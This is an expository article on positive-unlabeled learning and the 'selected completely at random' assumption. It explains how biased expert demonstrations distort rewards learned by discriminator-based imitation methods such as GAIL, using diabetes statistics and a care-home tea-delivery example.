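# Expert Demonstrations as a Biased Sample of Acceptable Behavior: The Selected-Completely-at-Random Assumption in Reward Learning

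## Learning from positive examples alone, and how demonstrations become a reward

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, engineers fit a scoring function to human evidence about good behavior instead of writing the function by hand. Reinforcement learning then uses the score, called the reward, to train a program. The program tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts it toward those that score well. One common form of evidence is the demonstration, a record of an expert doing the task. For example, an operator might guide a robot arm through a hundred clean grasps, or a skilled writer might answer a few thousand questions, and engineers derive the reward from those records.

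Demonstrations show only what to do. For examples of what to avoid, engineers usually use the behavior of the program being trained, which mixes good and bad in unknown proportions. Learning from some known good examples and a set of unlabeled ones is an established problem called positive-unlabeled (PU) learning. Most PU methods assume that the known good examples are a random sample of all the good ones, which is called the "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption. Expert demonstrations seldom satisfy it, because experts show the few ways of doing a task that come naturally to them and skip others that would also be acceptable. A reward learned under this assumption can therefore penalize acceptable behavior merely because no expert demonstrated it.

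### Classification when the negatives are missing

PU learning is a variant of classification, the task of sorting things into two classes by their features. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, use diabetes as their example. Each patient has a list of features x (age, family history, fatigue, blurred vision and so on) and a class y, which is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 for one without. Ordinary training supplies y for every patient, and an algorithm searches for the classifier g with the lowest risk, meaning the average penalty for its mistakes. Write L⁺ for the penalty on a patient who has diabetes, L⁻ for the penalty on one who does not, and α for the class prior, the share of positives in the population. The risk is

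R(g) = α E₊[L⁺] + (1 − α) E₋[L⁻],

where E₊ is an average over positives and E₋ an average over negatives.

Medical records rarely allow this. They list the diseases that doctors have found, and a missing entry may mean that the patient is healthy or that nobody tested them. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records* uses PU learning because a patient without a diagnosis code may still have the condition. PU learning therefore adds a third variable, s, for whether an example carries a label. A diagnosed patient has s = 1 and therefore y = 1, while an undiagnosed patient has s = 0 and y may be 0 or 1.

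In *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults*, Gwira, Fryar and Gu (2024) analyzed a national survey from 2021 to 2023 and found that 11.3% of US adults had diagnosed diabetes and another 4.5% had undiagnosed diabetes, for a total of 15.8%. The survey team could find the undiagnosed cases only because they also took blood from people who reported no diagnosis. In the notation above, α is 0.158, but someone with only the diagnoses would see 0.113. If that person treated everyone undiagnosed as healthy, which Bekker and Davis describe as the simplest and most naive assumption, they would train the classifier to label some people with diabetes as healthy.

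It is better to use the unlabeled data as what they are, a mixture. Suppose they are a random sample of the whole population. Then their features follow the density

f(x) = α f₊(x) + (1 − α) f₋(x),

with f₊ the density among positives and f₋ the density among negatives. Any average over the population splits in the same proportions. Take the average of L⁻, the penalty g would incur if every example were negative, and write Eᵤ for an average over the unlabeled data:

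Eᵤ[L⁻] = α E₊[L⁻] + (1 − α) E₋[L⁻].

Moving the positive term to the left gives

Eᵤ[L⁻] − α E₊[L⁻] = (1 − α) E₋[L⁻].

The right side is the part of the risk that seemed to require negative examples. The left side requires only unlabeled examples, positive examples and α. Substituting it into the original formula gives the PU risk:

R(g) = α E₊[L⁺] − α E₊[L⁻] + Eᵤ[L⁻].

Suppose a screening rule flags 20% of a random sample of adults and 80% of known diabetics. With 15.8% of adults diabetic, the rule correctly flags 0.158 × 0.80, or 12.6%, of all adults. The remaining 7.4% it flags are healthy. It also misses diabetics who make up 0.158 × 0.20, or 3.2%, of all adults. Its total error is therefore 10.5%, which can be calculated without identifying any healthy people.

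Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) observed in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* that training a flexible model, such as a neural network, can drive the estimate of the negative part, Eᵤ[L⁻] − α E₊[L⁻], below zero. A true risk cannot be negative, so this is a sign of overfitting. Their non-negative version replaces that part with zero whenever it turns negative.

### One data set or two

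PU data arise in two ways, and the difference determines what researchers can learn about α. In the one-sample scenario, researchers draw a single random sample from the population, and some of its positives get labels. A clinic's full patient list, with diagnoses recorded for some patients, is roughly like this. In the two-sample scenario, which Bekker and Davis call case-control, researchers collect positives and unlabeled examples separately, for example from a diabetes registry and a random sample of adults.

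The proportion of positives among the unlabeled examples differs between the two scenarios, because in a single sample the labeled positives are removed from the unlabeled set. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the proportion that remains as (1 − c)α / (1 − cα), where α is the proportion of positives in the full population and c is the label frequency, the fraction of positives that carry a label. In the diabetes example, c is 0.113/0.158, or about 0.72, so 5.1% of the undiagnosed have diabetes, compared with 15.8% of the full population. The derivation above requires unlabeled examples from the full population, so it applies to the two-sample scenario. Wang and colleagues found that two-sample methods perform significantly worse on one-sample data without an adjustment.

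One advantage of a single sample is that the fraction of its examples with labels estimates αc. Two separate sets don't provide this estimate, since the ratio of their sizes reflects only how many examples of each kind somebody chose to collect. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that α then cannot be identified. This is because solving the mixture equation for the negatives gives f₋(x) = (f(x) − α f₊(x)) / (1 − α), which is a valid density for every α small enough that α f₊(x) never exceeds f(x). For example, an α of 0.05 with one population of healthy people and an α of 0.15 with another would produce identical data.

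Determining α requires a further assumption. Bekker and Davis list several, including that some range of features contains only positives, in which case f(x)/f₊(x) equals α within that range. They hold that such an assumption is needed even with a single sample, because few labels could mean either that positives are rare or that they are rarely labeled. Elkan and Noto offer an estimator of α for a single sample, but its derivation assumes that a labeled example's features determine its class with certainty. Kiryo and colleagues treat α as known.

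Demonstrations and the learner's behavior form a two-sample problem, because experts produce one sample and the learner produces the other. Nobody labels the good parts of the learner's behavior, so anyone who applies the PU risk has to get the value of α from outside the data.

### The discriminator and its reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) defines its version of imitation learning as learning a task only from an expert's recorded behavior, without a reward signal or the chance to ask the expert for more data. The learner produces a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A rollout is the behavior that results from running the policy. The most direct approach, behavioral cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action at every step. Its errors compound because a mistake leads the policy into a situation absent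 from the demonstrations, where its next prediction is likely to be worse.

Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, works on the whole distribution of behavior instead. It adds a second network, the discriminator, which takes a situation and an action together (these now play the part of x) and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1. Training pushes D up on demonstrations and down on rollouts by maximizing

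(average over demonstrations of log D(x)) + (average over rollouts of log(1 − D(x))).

*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) states the objective this way. Ho and Ermon originally used the opposite convention, in which D is high for the learner and log D serves as a cost. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that most modern code treats the expert as class 1.

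Training repeats three steps. The current policy produces rollouts, the discriminator takes a training step to distinguish demonstrations from those rollouts, and the policy takes a reinforcement-learning step to increase its reward, which is usually log D(x) or −log(1 − D(x)). Both increase with D(x), so both reward the policy for behavior that the discriminator classifies as expert.

For any x, the best possible D is the frequency of x in the demonstrations divided by the sum of its frequencies in the demonstrations and the rollouts. If an action in a given situation makes up 3% of the demonstrations and 1% of the rollouts, D is 0.75 and the reward, −log(1 − D), is 1.39. Once the policy takes that action as often as the expert, D drops to 0.5 and the reward to 0.69, although the action is just as good as before. The reward depends only on these frequencies, not on whether the action is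 acceptable. Ho and Ermon prove that, aside from an optional term that keeps the policy varied, the method minimizes a distance between the distributions of the expert's and the policy's behavior, which is zero only when the two are identical.

This approach is effective for copying an expert. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every data set size Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60% of expert performance. Roboticists still train with discriminator rewards. *ADP* (2026), for example, uses one to shape how a humanoid walks. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) applied the approach to language models in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to write 4,000 demonstration answers, half for adults and half for children. They reduced each answer to eight features, including length, topic and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness,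 then fitted a discriminator for each audience and used log D as the reward for a much smaller model. Scored by a judge model, the trained model beat the original small model in 72.1% of the comparisons that were not ties, while plain supervised training on the same answers reached 79.0%. Applying the reward after supervised training worked best, raising the figure to 85.8%.

### Why rollouts are unlabeled

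GAIL's discriminator is an ordinary classifier trained with demonstrations as positives and rollouts as negatives. Labeling every rollout negative is reasonable early in training, when the policy acts more or less at random and almost never does anything acceptable. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the label becomes inaccurate as the policy improves. When a robot starts to complete its task, some rollouts are successes, but the discriminator is still trained to classify them as negatives. It can then tell these successes from the demonstrations only by incidental features, such as the lighting in the camera images.

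Incidental differences between expert and learner can harm training well before the policy performs well. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot moves a peg to strike a ball, reports a GAIL run that was numerically stable but produced poor play. The discriminator had learned a sensible pattern, that experts stay close to the ball. But expert actions ranged over ±0.2 meters per second and the learner's over ±1.0, so the discriminator may have been telling them apart by speed alone.

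Xu and Denil propose training the classifier to distinguish success from failure instead. Demonstrations are then known successes, and rollouts are an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures, which is the PU setting. They train the classifier on the non-negative PU risk and report a large improvement over GAIL.

This changes α to mean the share of acceptable behavior in the rollouts, which should rise as training succeeds. The share of diabetics in a country shifts over decades, but the rollouts change with every policy update, and we can't calculate the new α from two-sample data. A fixed guess that is about right early in training may therefore be far too low by the end.

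Even with a correct α, a harder problem remains. The PU identity subtracts the positives' contribution from the mixture, and it computes that contribution from the labeled positives, so they must be representative of all positives. Diagnosed diabetics are not fully representative of all diabetics. The percentages that Gwira and colleagues report imply that doctors had diagnosed about 61% of cases among adults under 40 and 75% among those aged 60 and over, so the diagnosed patients skew older. Suppose the screening rule from earlier, which flags 80% of diagnosed diabetics, flags only 40% of the undiagnosed. Its true error would then be 14.1%, but the PU risk would still be 10.5%, and nothing in the data would reveal the discrepancy.

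Demonstrations must meet a stricter requirement, because they have to represent every acceptable thing a policy might do. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) observes that adversarial methods rely heavily on the coverage and quality of the teacher's samples, and that researchers make the problem worse by limiting the number of samples. Collecting more would be of limited help. All 4,000 demonstrations in the study by Wiliński and colleagues came from GPT-5.1, and 40,000 more would give a finer picture of how that model answers questions but reveal little about other answers that an adult or a child's parents would have been just as happy with. Anyone who uses demonstrations as the positive class in the PU risk is therefore assuming, knowingly or not, that they are a sample of some particular population,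 which the formula does not specify.

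## What the selected-completely-at-random assumption says

Elkan and Noto expressed the requirement that labeled positives represent all positives as two equations in the features x, the class y and the label variable s. The first states that only positives get labels:

Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 0) = 0.

The second is the SCAR assumption itself:

Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1) = c.

The assumption is that every positive example has the same chance c of getting a label, whatever its features. In the diabetes example, a 30-year-old diabetic with mild symptoms and a 70-year-old diabetic with severe ones would have to be equally likely to have a diagnosis.

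### How one constant corrects a classifier

Suppose an engineer trains an ordinary classifier to tell labeled examples from unlabeled ones, as if the unlabeled ones were all negative. Its ideal output is g(x) = Pr(s = 1 | x), the probability that an example with features x carries a label. The engineer actually wants Pr(y = 1 | x), the probability that the example is positive. Elkan and Noto's lemma connects the two. Under SCAR,

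Pr(y = 1 | x) = Pr(s = 1 | x) / c.

The proof is short:

Pr(s = 1 | x) = Pr(y = 1 and s = 1 | x)

= Pr(y = 1 | x) × Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

= Pr(y = 1 | x) × Pr(s = 1 | y = 1)

= Pr(y = 1 | x) × c.

The first line holds because every labeled example is positive. The second applies the product rule for conditional probabilities. The third uses SCAR to drop x from the probability that a positive example is labeled, and the last writes that probability as c. Dividing both sides by c gives the lemma.

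Dividing g by the positive constant c doesn't change the order of the examples, so g already ranks them by their probability of being positive. A clinic that only wants to know whom to test first doesn't need c. If it needs a yes-or-no answer for each patient, it uses c to move the cutoff on g from 0.5 to 0.5c.

To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average g over held-out labeled examples. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labeled a fifth of the positives, so the true value of c was 0.2, and averaging over 20 labeled examples gave an estimate of 0.193. Given c, the probability that an unlabeled example is positive is ((1 − c)/c) × g(x)/(1 − g(x)). If c is 0.2 and g(x) is 0.1, the probability is 0.44, so a training algorithm can count the example as 0.44 of a positive and 0.56 of a negative.

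Assuming SCAR when it is true can improve accuracy and shorten training. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) gave every positive example a 50% chance of being labeled and compared a method that assumes SCAR with one that lets the chance vary between examples. The SCAR method was more accurate on four of seven data sets, tied on one, and trained faster on all seven. On a sample of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it reached 81.0% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for the other method, and trained in about a fifth of the time.

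This convenience probably explains why researchers keep assuming SCAR even though few of them defend it. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) describes it as the most widely used and most restrictive constraint on labeling, and *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) calls it strong and usually unrealistic.

### When the chance of a label varies

To describe what happens without SCAR, let the chance of a label depend on the features:

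e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x).

This is the propensity score, a term from causal inference, where it means the probability that someone with features x receives a treatment. In PU learning it applies only to positives and covers every step between being positive and having a recorded label. For a diabetic patient, it is the chance that a doctor runs the test multiplied by the chance that the result gets into the record. The label frequency c is the average of e(x) over all positives.

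The propensity score determines how the labeled examples differ from the positives as a whole. Let f_labeled be the density of features among labeled examples and f₊ the density among positives. Since every labeled example is positive, f_labeled(x) is the density of x given both s = 1 and y = 1. Bayes' rule turns this into

f_labeled(x) = Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 1) × f₊(x) / Pr(s = 1 | y = 1)

= (e(x)/c) f₊(x).

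The density of labeled examples is f_labeled(x) = (e(x)/c) f₊(x), where f₊ is the density of all positives, e(x) is the chance that a positive x is labeled, and c is the average of that chance over all positives. Positives with an above-average chance of a label are therefore overrepresented among the labeled examples. The two densities are identical exactly when e(x) = c wherever positives occur, so SCAR is equivalent to f_labeled = f₊.

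Suppose a care home wants a robot to bring its residents tea. It films 1,000 deliveries by its staff, and a supervisor marks some of the acceptable ones as demonstrations. In behavior A, the carer hands over the cup. In B, the carer sets it on the table beside the resident, which residents like just as well. In C, the carer puts it on the arm of the chair, which is acceptable if the arm is wide enough, but the recorded features don't include the width. The supervisor prefers clips that show the carer and resident close together, so marks half of the acceptable A and C deliveries but only one in twenty of the B deliveries.

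| Behavior | Deliveries | Acceptable | Marked as demonstrations | Chance of being acceptable | Propensity score e(x) | Chance of being marked, g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hands over the cup | 400 | 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B: sets it on the table | 400 | 400 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C: puts it on the chair arm | 200 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 270 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

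Here α is 0.9 and c is 270/900, or 0.3. B makes up 44% of the acceptable deliveries but only 7% of the demonstrations, because its share is multiplied by e(B)/c, which is one sixth.

### How the ranking fails

Without its third line, the lemma's proof gives g(x) = e(x) × Pr(y = 1 | x). A low score can therefore mean that a behavior is probably unacceptable, or that it is acceptable but the supervisor seldom marks it. B is certain to be acceptable but scores only 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, while C is acceptable half the time and scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Even a classifier that has learned these probabilities perfectly will rank C, which may leave the cup on the floor, above B, which leaves it safely on a table.

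Dividing by a constant can't repair this, because A and B need different divisors. Dividing by the true c gives A a probability of 1.67, which is visibly impossible, but a different estimate of c can hide the error. Elkan and Noto prefer the average as an estimator, but they also consider the largest value of g, which is 0.5 here. With that divisor, A gets 1, C gets 0.5 and B gets 0.1. All three are valid probabilities, and the values for A and C are correct, but B's value treats nine in ten B deliveries as unacceptable. The implied α is therefore 0.54 instead of 0.9.

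Some biased selection still preserves the ranking, for example when experts are always more likely to select the more clearly acceptable behavior. The supervisor instead habitually favors the doubtful C over the safe B.

Teisseyre and colleagues devised a test that might alert the care home. Under SCAR, f_labeled equals f₊, so they compare the labeled examples with a reconstructed set of positives. This set contains the labeled examples plus enough of the highest-scoring unlabeled ones to reach the number of positives that α implies. They then repeatedly assign artificial labels at random within the set to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

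With α at 0.9, a third of the reconstructed set would be B deliveries, compared with 7% of the demonstrations, and the test should reject SCAR. If the care home used 0.54 instead, the only B deliveries in the set would be the 20 that the supervisor marked. They would be 4% of the set, so the supervisor would appear to have marked B too often. The test's result depends on α, and the methods that estimate α from the data alone usually assume SCAR.

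### Accuracy, the class prior and coverage

SCAR can fail even when the labels contain no errors, though people can easily confuse the two conditions. All 270 of the supervisor's demonstrations are acceptable, so Elkan and Noto's first equation holds, but SCAR still fails. Checking demonstrations for mistakes improves their accuracy but does not affect whether they represent the alternatives.

SCAR is also separate from knowledge of the class prior, α. If somebody told the care home that α is 0.9, it could calculate c correctly but would still give B a probability of 0.17. SCAR doesn't supply α either, and Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, show how much error can result from not knowing it. Suppose all examples have identical features, and either 10% or 90% of them are positive. SCAR holds trivially, and the data look the same in both cases.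 The best classifier labels every example negative in the first case and positive in the second, so it is wrong 10% of the time in each. A learner that has only the data must use the same label in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong 90% of the time. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that without α no learner can guarantee an error below max(α, 1 − α)/min(α, 1 − α) times the best achievable, which is a factor of nine in this example.

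Finally, demonstrations can cover every acceptable behavior without satisfying SCAR. Coverage corresponds to the positivity condition,

e(x) > 0 for every positive x,

which Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, adopt along with most earlier work on biased labeling. It allows them to reverse the density formula into f₊(x) = c f_labeled(x)/e(x), and so recover the positives from a biased sample if they know the propensity scores. SCAR implies positivity as long as somebody labels anything at all. Positivity doesn't imply SCAR, since B satisfies it with a propensity score of just 0.05. Where e(x) is zero, the formula would divide by zero, and the data can't settle whether the behavior is acceptable.

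Positivity concerns probabilities, so a particular set of demonstrations can lack a behavior even when the condition holds. If B makes up 7% of the supervisor's demonstrations, ten of them chosen at random would contain no B 46% of the time. In causal inference, positivity means that every kind of person in a population has some chance of the treatment. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity, which separates cases that cannot occur from cases that happen to be missing from the sample.

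More demonstrations fix that problem, and how many are needed depends on how uneven the selection is. Mansouri and Ben-David measure the unevenness by r, the smallest ratio of a group's share of the labeled examples to its share of all positives. They show that, if an error-free classifier exists, the number of labeled examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to 1/r. In the care home r is one sixth, so a comparable task would need about six times as many demonstrations as under SCAR.

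### Weaker assumptions and the analogy with missing data

Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, proposed a weaker condition, selected at random (SAR), which allows the chance of a label to depend only on the observed features x. SCAR is the special case in which e(x) is constant. The supervisor's choices satisfy SAR because the type of delivery fully determines the chance that an acceptable one gets marked. Kumagai and colleagues give an example from computer security, where the positives come from public blocklists that contain mostly well-known kinds of malicious activity.

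Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, put everything else into a third category, selected not at random (SNAR), in which the chance of a label depends on the probability of being positive even after accounting for the features. Their example is someone who bookmarks interesting web pages. A moderately interesting page appeals to this reader on some days and not on others, and the chance of a bookmark may depend on how strong the appeal is. If the recorded features fully captured the appeal, this would be SAR, since the chance of a label would still be a function of x. It becomes SNAR when two pages look the same in the data but one appeals to the reader more often. The same problem would arise if a supervisor tended to pick residents who are always pleased with their tea over those who are pleased only on good days, and the data didn't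 record which residents were which.

These names follow the standard vocabulary for missing data. Statisticians call a value "missing completely at random" if the chance of losing it depends on nothing, "missing at random" if it depends only on observed data, and "missing not at random" if it depends on the lost value itself. Elkan and Noto named SCAR by analogy with the first, though the analogy holds only among positives. In PU data every negative label is missing, so whether a label is missing always depends on its value. Bekker and colleagues point out that all PU data, including SCAR data, are missing not at random in the statisticians' sense.

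Because of this difference, two standard remedies for missing data fail on PU data. When values are missing completely at random, an analyst can discard the incomplete records and work with the rest, but doing that with PU data would leave only positives. The other remedy weights each complete record by the inverse of its chance of being complete. A negative has no chance of a label, so it is never among the records being weighted. Methods that weight by the propensity score therefore need a different formula for PU data.

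### What SCAR means for demonstrations and rollouts

In the care home, all the deliveries come from one set of recordings, and the supervisor labels some of them. Demonstrations and rollouts, by contrast, are two separate samples, and nobody selects the demonstrations from the rollouts. *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk, 2023) defines this two-sample scenario without the variable s. Under its definition, the labeled examples come from the distribution of positives in the unlabeled population, which makes SCAR true automatically. A medical researcher who draws from a complete registry of patients might reasonably accept that, but it is unclear whether demonstrations come from the distribution of acceptable behavior in the rollouts.

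In the PU risk, demonstrations have to represent the positives in the unlabeled data, which here are the current policy's acceptable rollouts. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives a version of SCAR that fits this case, requiring labeled and unlabeled positives to have the same distribution of features. Taken literally, this requires experts to demonstrate each behavior in the same proportion as it occurs among the policy's acceptable rollouts.

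This differs from requiring that demonstrations represent everything people would approve of. Even if a company collected a random sample of all acceptable ways to serve tea, SCAR would fail for any policy that preferred one of them.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, explicitly adopt the literal reading. They want a robot to learn which states to avoid, so they treat demonstrated states as allowed and the policy's states as unlabeled. They explain that SCAR requires the expert and the policy to behave similarly everywhere outside the forbidden region. This is plausible in one of their tasks, which rewards a simulated robot for running in a wide circle but confines it to a narrow band. Inside the band, the expert and the policy move through much the same area.

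Peng and Billard's follow-up, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), concedes that the assumption could be unrealistic and that it restricts the method to specific environments. The follow-up instead classifies a state the policy visits as forbidden if it is far enough from the demonstrated states. This replaces SCAR with a distance threshold, and if the threshold is zero, nearly every state that no expert visited counts as forbidden.

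If SCAR did hold in this sense, even an ordinary discriminator would produce a sensible reward. Let f(x) be the density of all rollouts and p(x) the probability that a rollout with features x is acceptable. The acceptable rollouts then have density p(x)f(x)/α, and under SCAR the demonstrations have the same density. Substituting this into the best discriminator, f_labeled(x)/(f_labeled(x) + f(x)), gives

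D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + α).

This score increases with p(x), so the discriminator would rank behaviors by their probability of being acceptable. Every behavior certain to be acceptable would get the same score, 1/(1 + α), regardless of the style in which the policy performed it.

Whether this happens depends on the policy. The supervisor's demonstrations are 74% A, 7% B and 19% C. Suppose a beginner policy produces 1,000 rollouts and spills the tea in 920 of them. The rest are 20 A, 20 B and 40 C, and half of the C rollouts are acceptable. Its acceptable rollouts are divided equally among the three behaviors, unlike the demonstrations, so SCAR fails. The best discriminator gives A a score of 0.97, C 0.82 and B 0.79, so C, the doubtful behavior, again ranks above B, a safe one.

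The beginner's clumsiness isn't the cause, because a clumsy policy can still satisfy SCAR exactly. One example is a policy that produces 936 spills, 40 A, 4 B and 20 C, where half of the C are acceptable. Its few successes occur in the same proportions as the demonstrations, so the discriminator scores A and B at 0.95 and C at 0.90, which is the right order.

Suppose a competent policy with a different style never spills and delivers 100 cups by A and 900 by B. Every rollout is acceptable, yet SCAR fails much more badly than for the first beginner. The demonstrations contain ten A for each B, while the rollouts contain nine B for each A. To get the demonstrations' ratio by selecting from these rollouts, labeling an A would have to be ninety times as likely as labeling a B. In the original recordings the factor was ten, and the supervisor hasn't changed. With two-sample data, the propensity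 score therefore depends on both the expert and the current policy, and it changes whenever the policy does.

The demonstrations also include C, which this policy never performs, so they cannot all have been selected from its rollouts. Neither SCAR nor SAR allows for this. Mansouri and Ben-David study it as "positive covariate shift" and find that learning becomes much harder. With a finite number of possible examples, the data needed can grow at least as fast as the square root of that number, even for very simple classifiers and a moderate r. Learning becomes manageable again under the additional assumption that examples close to one another always belong to the same class.

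A policy that copies the demonstrations perfectly, including the staff's preference for a wide chair arm, satisfies SCAR. Its α is 1, and the formula for D gives every behavior a score of 0.5. This is correct because all the policy's behavior is acceptable, but the policy can't learn anything from a reward that is the same for every behavior.

SCAR can therefore hold at some points in training and fail at others. Xu and Denil keep α fixed in their experiments, but updating it would not be enough, because the proportions of A, B and C among the acceptable rollouts can also change. They draw their unlabeled examples from a replay buffer, which stores the policy's past behavior. The buffer slows the change by mixing old rollouts with new ones, but SCAR then has to hold for the mixture.

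Ordinary adversarial imitation trains the policy to make its rollouts match the demonstrations, which pushes it toward one point where SCAR holds. To reach that point, the policy that prefers the table would have to cut B from 90% of its deliveries to 7%, even though the residents had no complaint about any of them.

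## How demonstrators select what they show, and what an absence implies

In the care home, B, setting the cup on the table, is rare in the demonstrations because of the supervisor's taste in clips. In most data sets the reason for a gap is harder to find. A behavior may be missing because it is dangerous, because the experts never thought of it, because the robot's controls make it awkward, or because somebody deleted the recordings. The demonstrations look the same in all these cases, so an engineer can't draw a conclusion from a missing behavior without knowing something about how the demonstrators chose what to show.

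### What the demonstrations might be a sample of

A "representative" set of demonstrations could represent what the expert does, what succeeds at the task, or what is acceptable, which are overlapping but different populations. In the care home, the staff mostly do A and B. If the task is to get tea to a resident, success also includes waking the resident from a nap to hand over the cup, which the resident would not approve of. Acceptable behavior excludes that, but it includes things no carer does, such as wheeling the cup over on a tray, and some failures, such as turning back because the resident is on the telephone.

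A recording is direct evidence only of what the expert does. Checking the outcome shows whether the attempt succeeded, but not what else people would have accepted. The same recordings can therefore be a fair sample of the expert's behavior and a biased sample of acceptable behavior. An expert's habits don't bias GAIL, which trains a policy to match the expert's own behavior, but they do bias a classifier meant to recognize acceptable behavior.

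Whether an action succeeds also depends on who performs it. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) found in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* that robots often failed when they imitated some demonstrations, even though all the demonstrations had succeeded. For example, a person operating a robot arm may manage to lift a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but a policy that copies this grip may drop the spoon.

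### Habit and personal style

When people operate a robot arm to pick up a nut and put it on a peg, some move across the table and then down to the nut, while others move down first and then across. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) describes such differences as subconscious choices that do not matter to the people who make them.

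Differences in style between operators can matter a great deal in training. In a simulated version of the task, a policy trained on 30 demonstrations from one operator succeeded 13.3% of the time. Adding ten more from the same operator raised this to 26.7%, while adding ten from an operator who approached the nut differently lowered it to 7.3%. A type of model designed to represent two separate styles showed the same pattern, succeeding 29.3% of the time with the same operator's additions and 4.7% with the other operator's. The results varied widely between training runs, and the operators may also have differed in skill, so style may not explain the whole gap.

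Gandhi and colleagues saw a similar effect on a real robot. One operator recorded 15 demonstrations of sliding a fried egg from a pan onto a plate, always by tilting the pan forward. Four other people then gave five demonstrations each without guidance, and their methods varied, with one tilting the pan sideways. Either direction was presumably acceptable, but adding the new data cut the policy's success rate from 60% to an average of 30%.

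Demonstrators differ in style even when the equipment and task are identical. In *TRIP-Bag*, Myers, Yamsani and colleagues (2026) had ten novices each make ten attempts to crack open a toy egg with two robot arms. Plots of where the arms met show a distinct zone for each person, although the paper gives no statistic for the overlap between zones. One user's zone also shifted between locations, which Myers and colleagues attribute largely to changes in posture caused by the height and placement of the equipment. A person's style can therefore be stable within a session but change with the location.

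Habit makes the propensity score high for the demonstrator's usual method and close to zero for the alternatives. Recording the same person for longer does little to change this.

### Showing the best way, and showing what teaches

Experts also tend to demonstrate the way they consider best, and a common model of their behavior assumes this. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a "literal" human, who tries to do the task well and gives a demonstration d with probability proportional to exp(r(d)), where r(d) is its reward. A demonstration worth three points less than the best one is about a twentieth as likely to appear, although it might be entirely acceptable.

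In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compared people doing a task with people teaching it. In one experiment, 60 people moved through a grid of tiles toward a goal. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or cost two points. All participants knew which colors were safe. Those in the "Do" group were paid only for their own points. Those in the "Show" group knew that another person would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that this learner's points would add to their bonus.

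The "Do" group took efficient routes, so an observer who saw them avoid purple tiles could not always tell whether purple was dangerous or merely out of the way. The "Show" group visited a greater variety of safe colors, with an average entropy (a measure of variety) of 0.50 compared with 0.39. They also revisited tiles more often, an average of 1.38 times compared with 0.10. They earned just as much, and a standard algorithm for inferring rewards learned the true values better from their routes.

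Teaching can therefore widen the range of acceptable behavior that demonstrations cover, but it does not produce a random sample of it. Retracing steps was about 14 times as common in the "Show" group, and an engineer who treated these frequencies as typical would conclude that crossing a grid properly involves frequent backtracking. Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain in separate work that when a demonstrator and an observer both understand that the purpose is to teach, they can give special meaning to a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration. An algorithm that does not account for this purpose may treat the exaggeration as part of the task.

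Teaching can also narrow what people show. In another experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, 60 people moved toward one of three goals. Some routes made the intended goal obvious early, while others were consistent with a different goal for most of the way. On the trials where this difference mattered, participants who were teaching chose the more revealing route 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task. The ambiguous routes also reached the goal, but the teachers had a reason to avoid them.

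### Controls, bodies and deleted recordings

People usually demonstrate a task for a robot through some device, which affects what they show. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, represent this by passing the person's own policy through a "modality modifier", a function that represents the bias of the controls. A joystick, for example, makes it easy to move in straight lines.

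One person demonstrated three tasks 100 times with each of three methods, so that differences in personal style would not be mistaken for effects of the controls. The methods were guiding the robot arm by hand, moving a virtual-reality controller, and using a spacemouse, a type of joystick. The two remote methods generally produced paths that spread over more of the space. In the task of turning a glass upside down, the hand-guided paths largely overlapped because the arm had to work close to the limits of its joints. In the task of pressing a sanitizer pump, hand guiding recorded the arm's positions but not the force on the pump. Replaying those positions failed at first, and the corrected recordings were jerky, so the data misrepresented how the person had pressed the pump, which they had done without difficulty.

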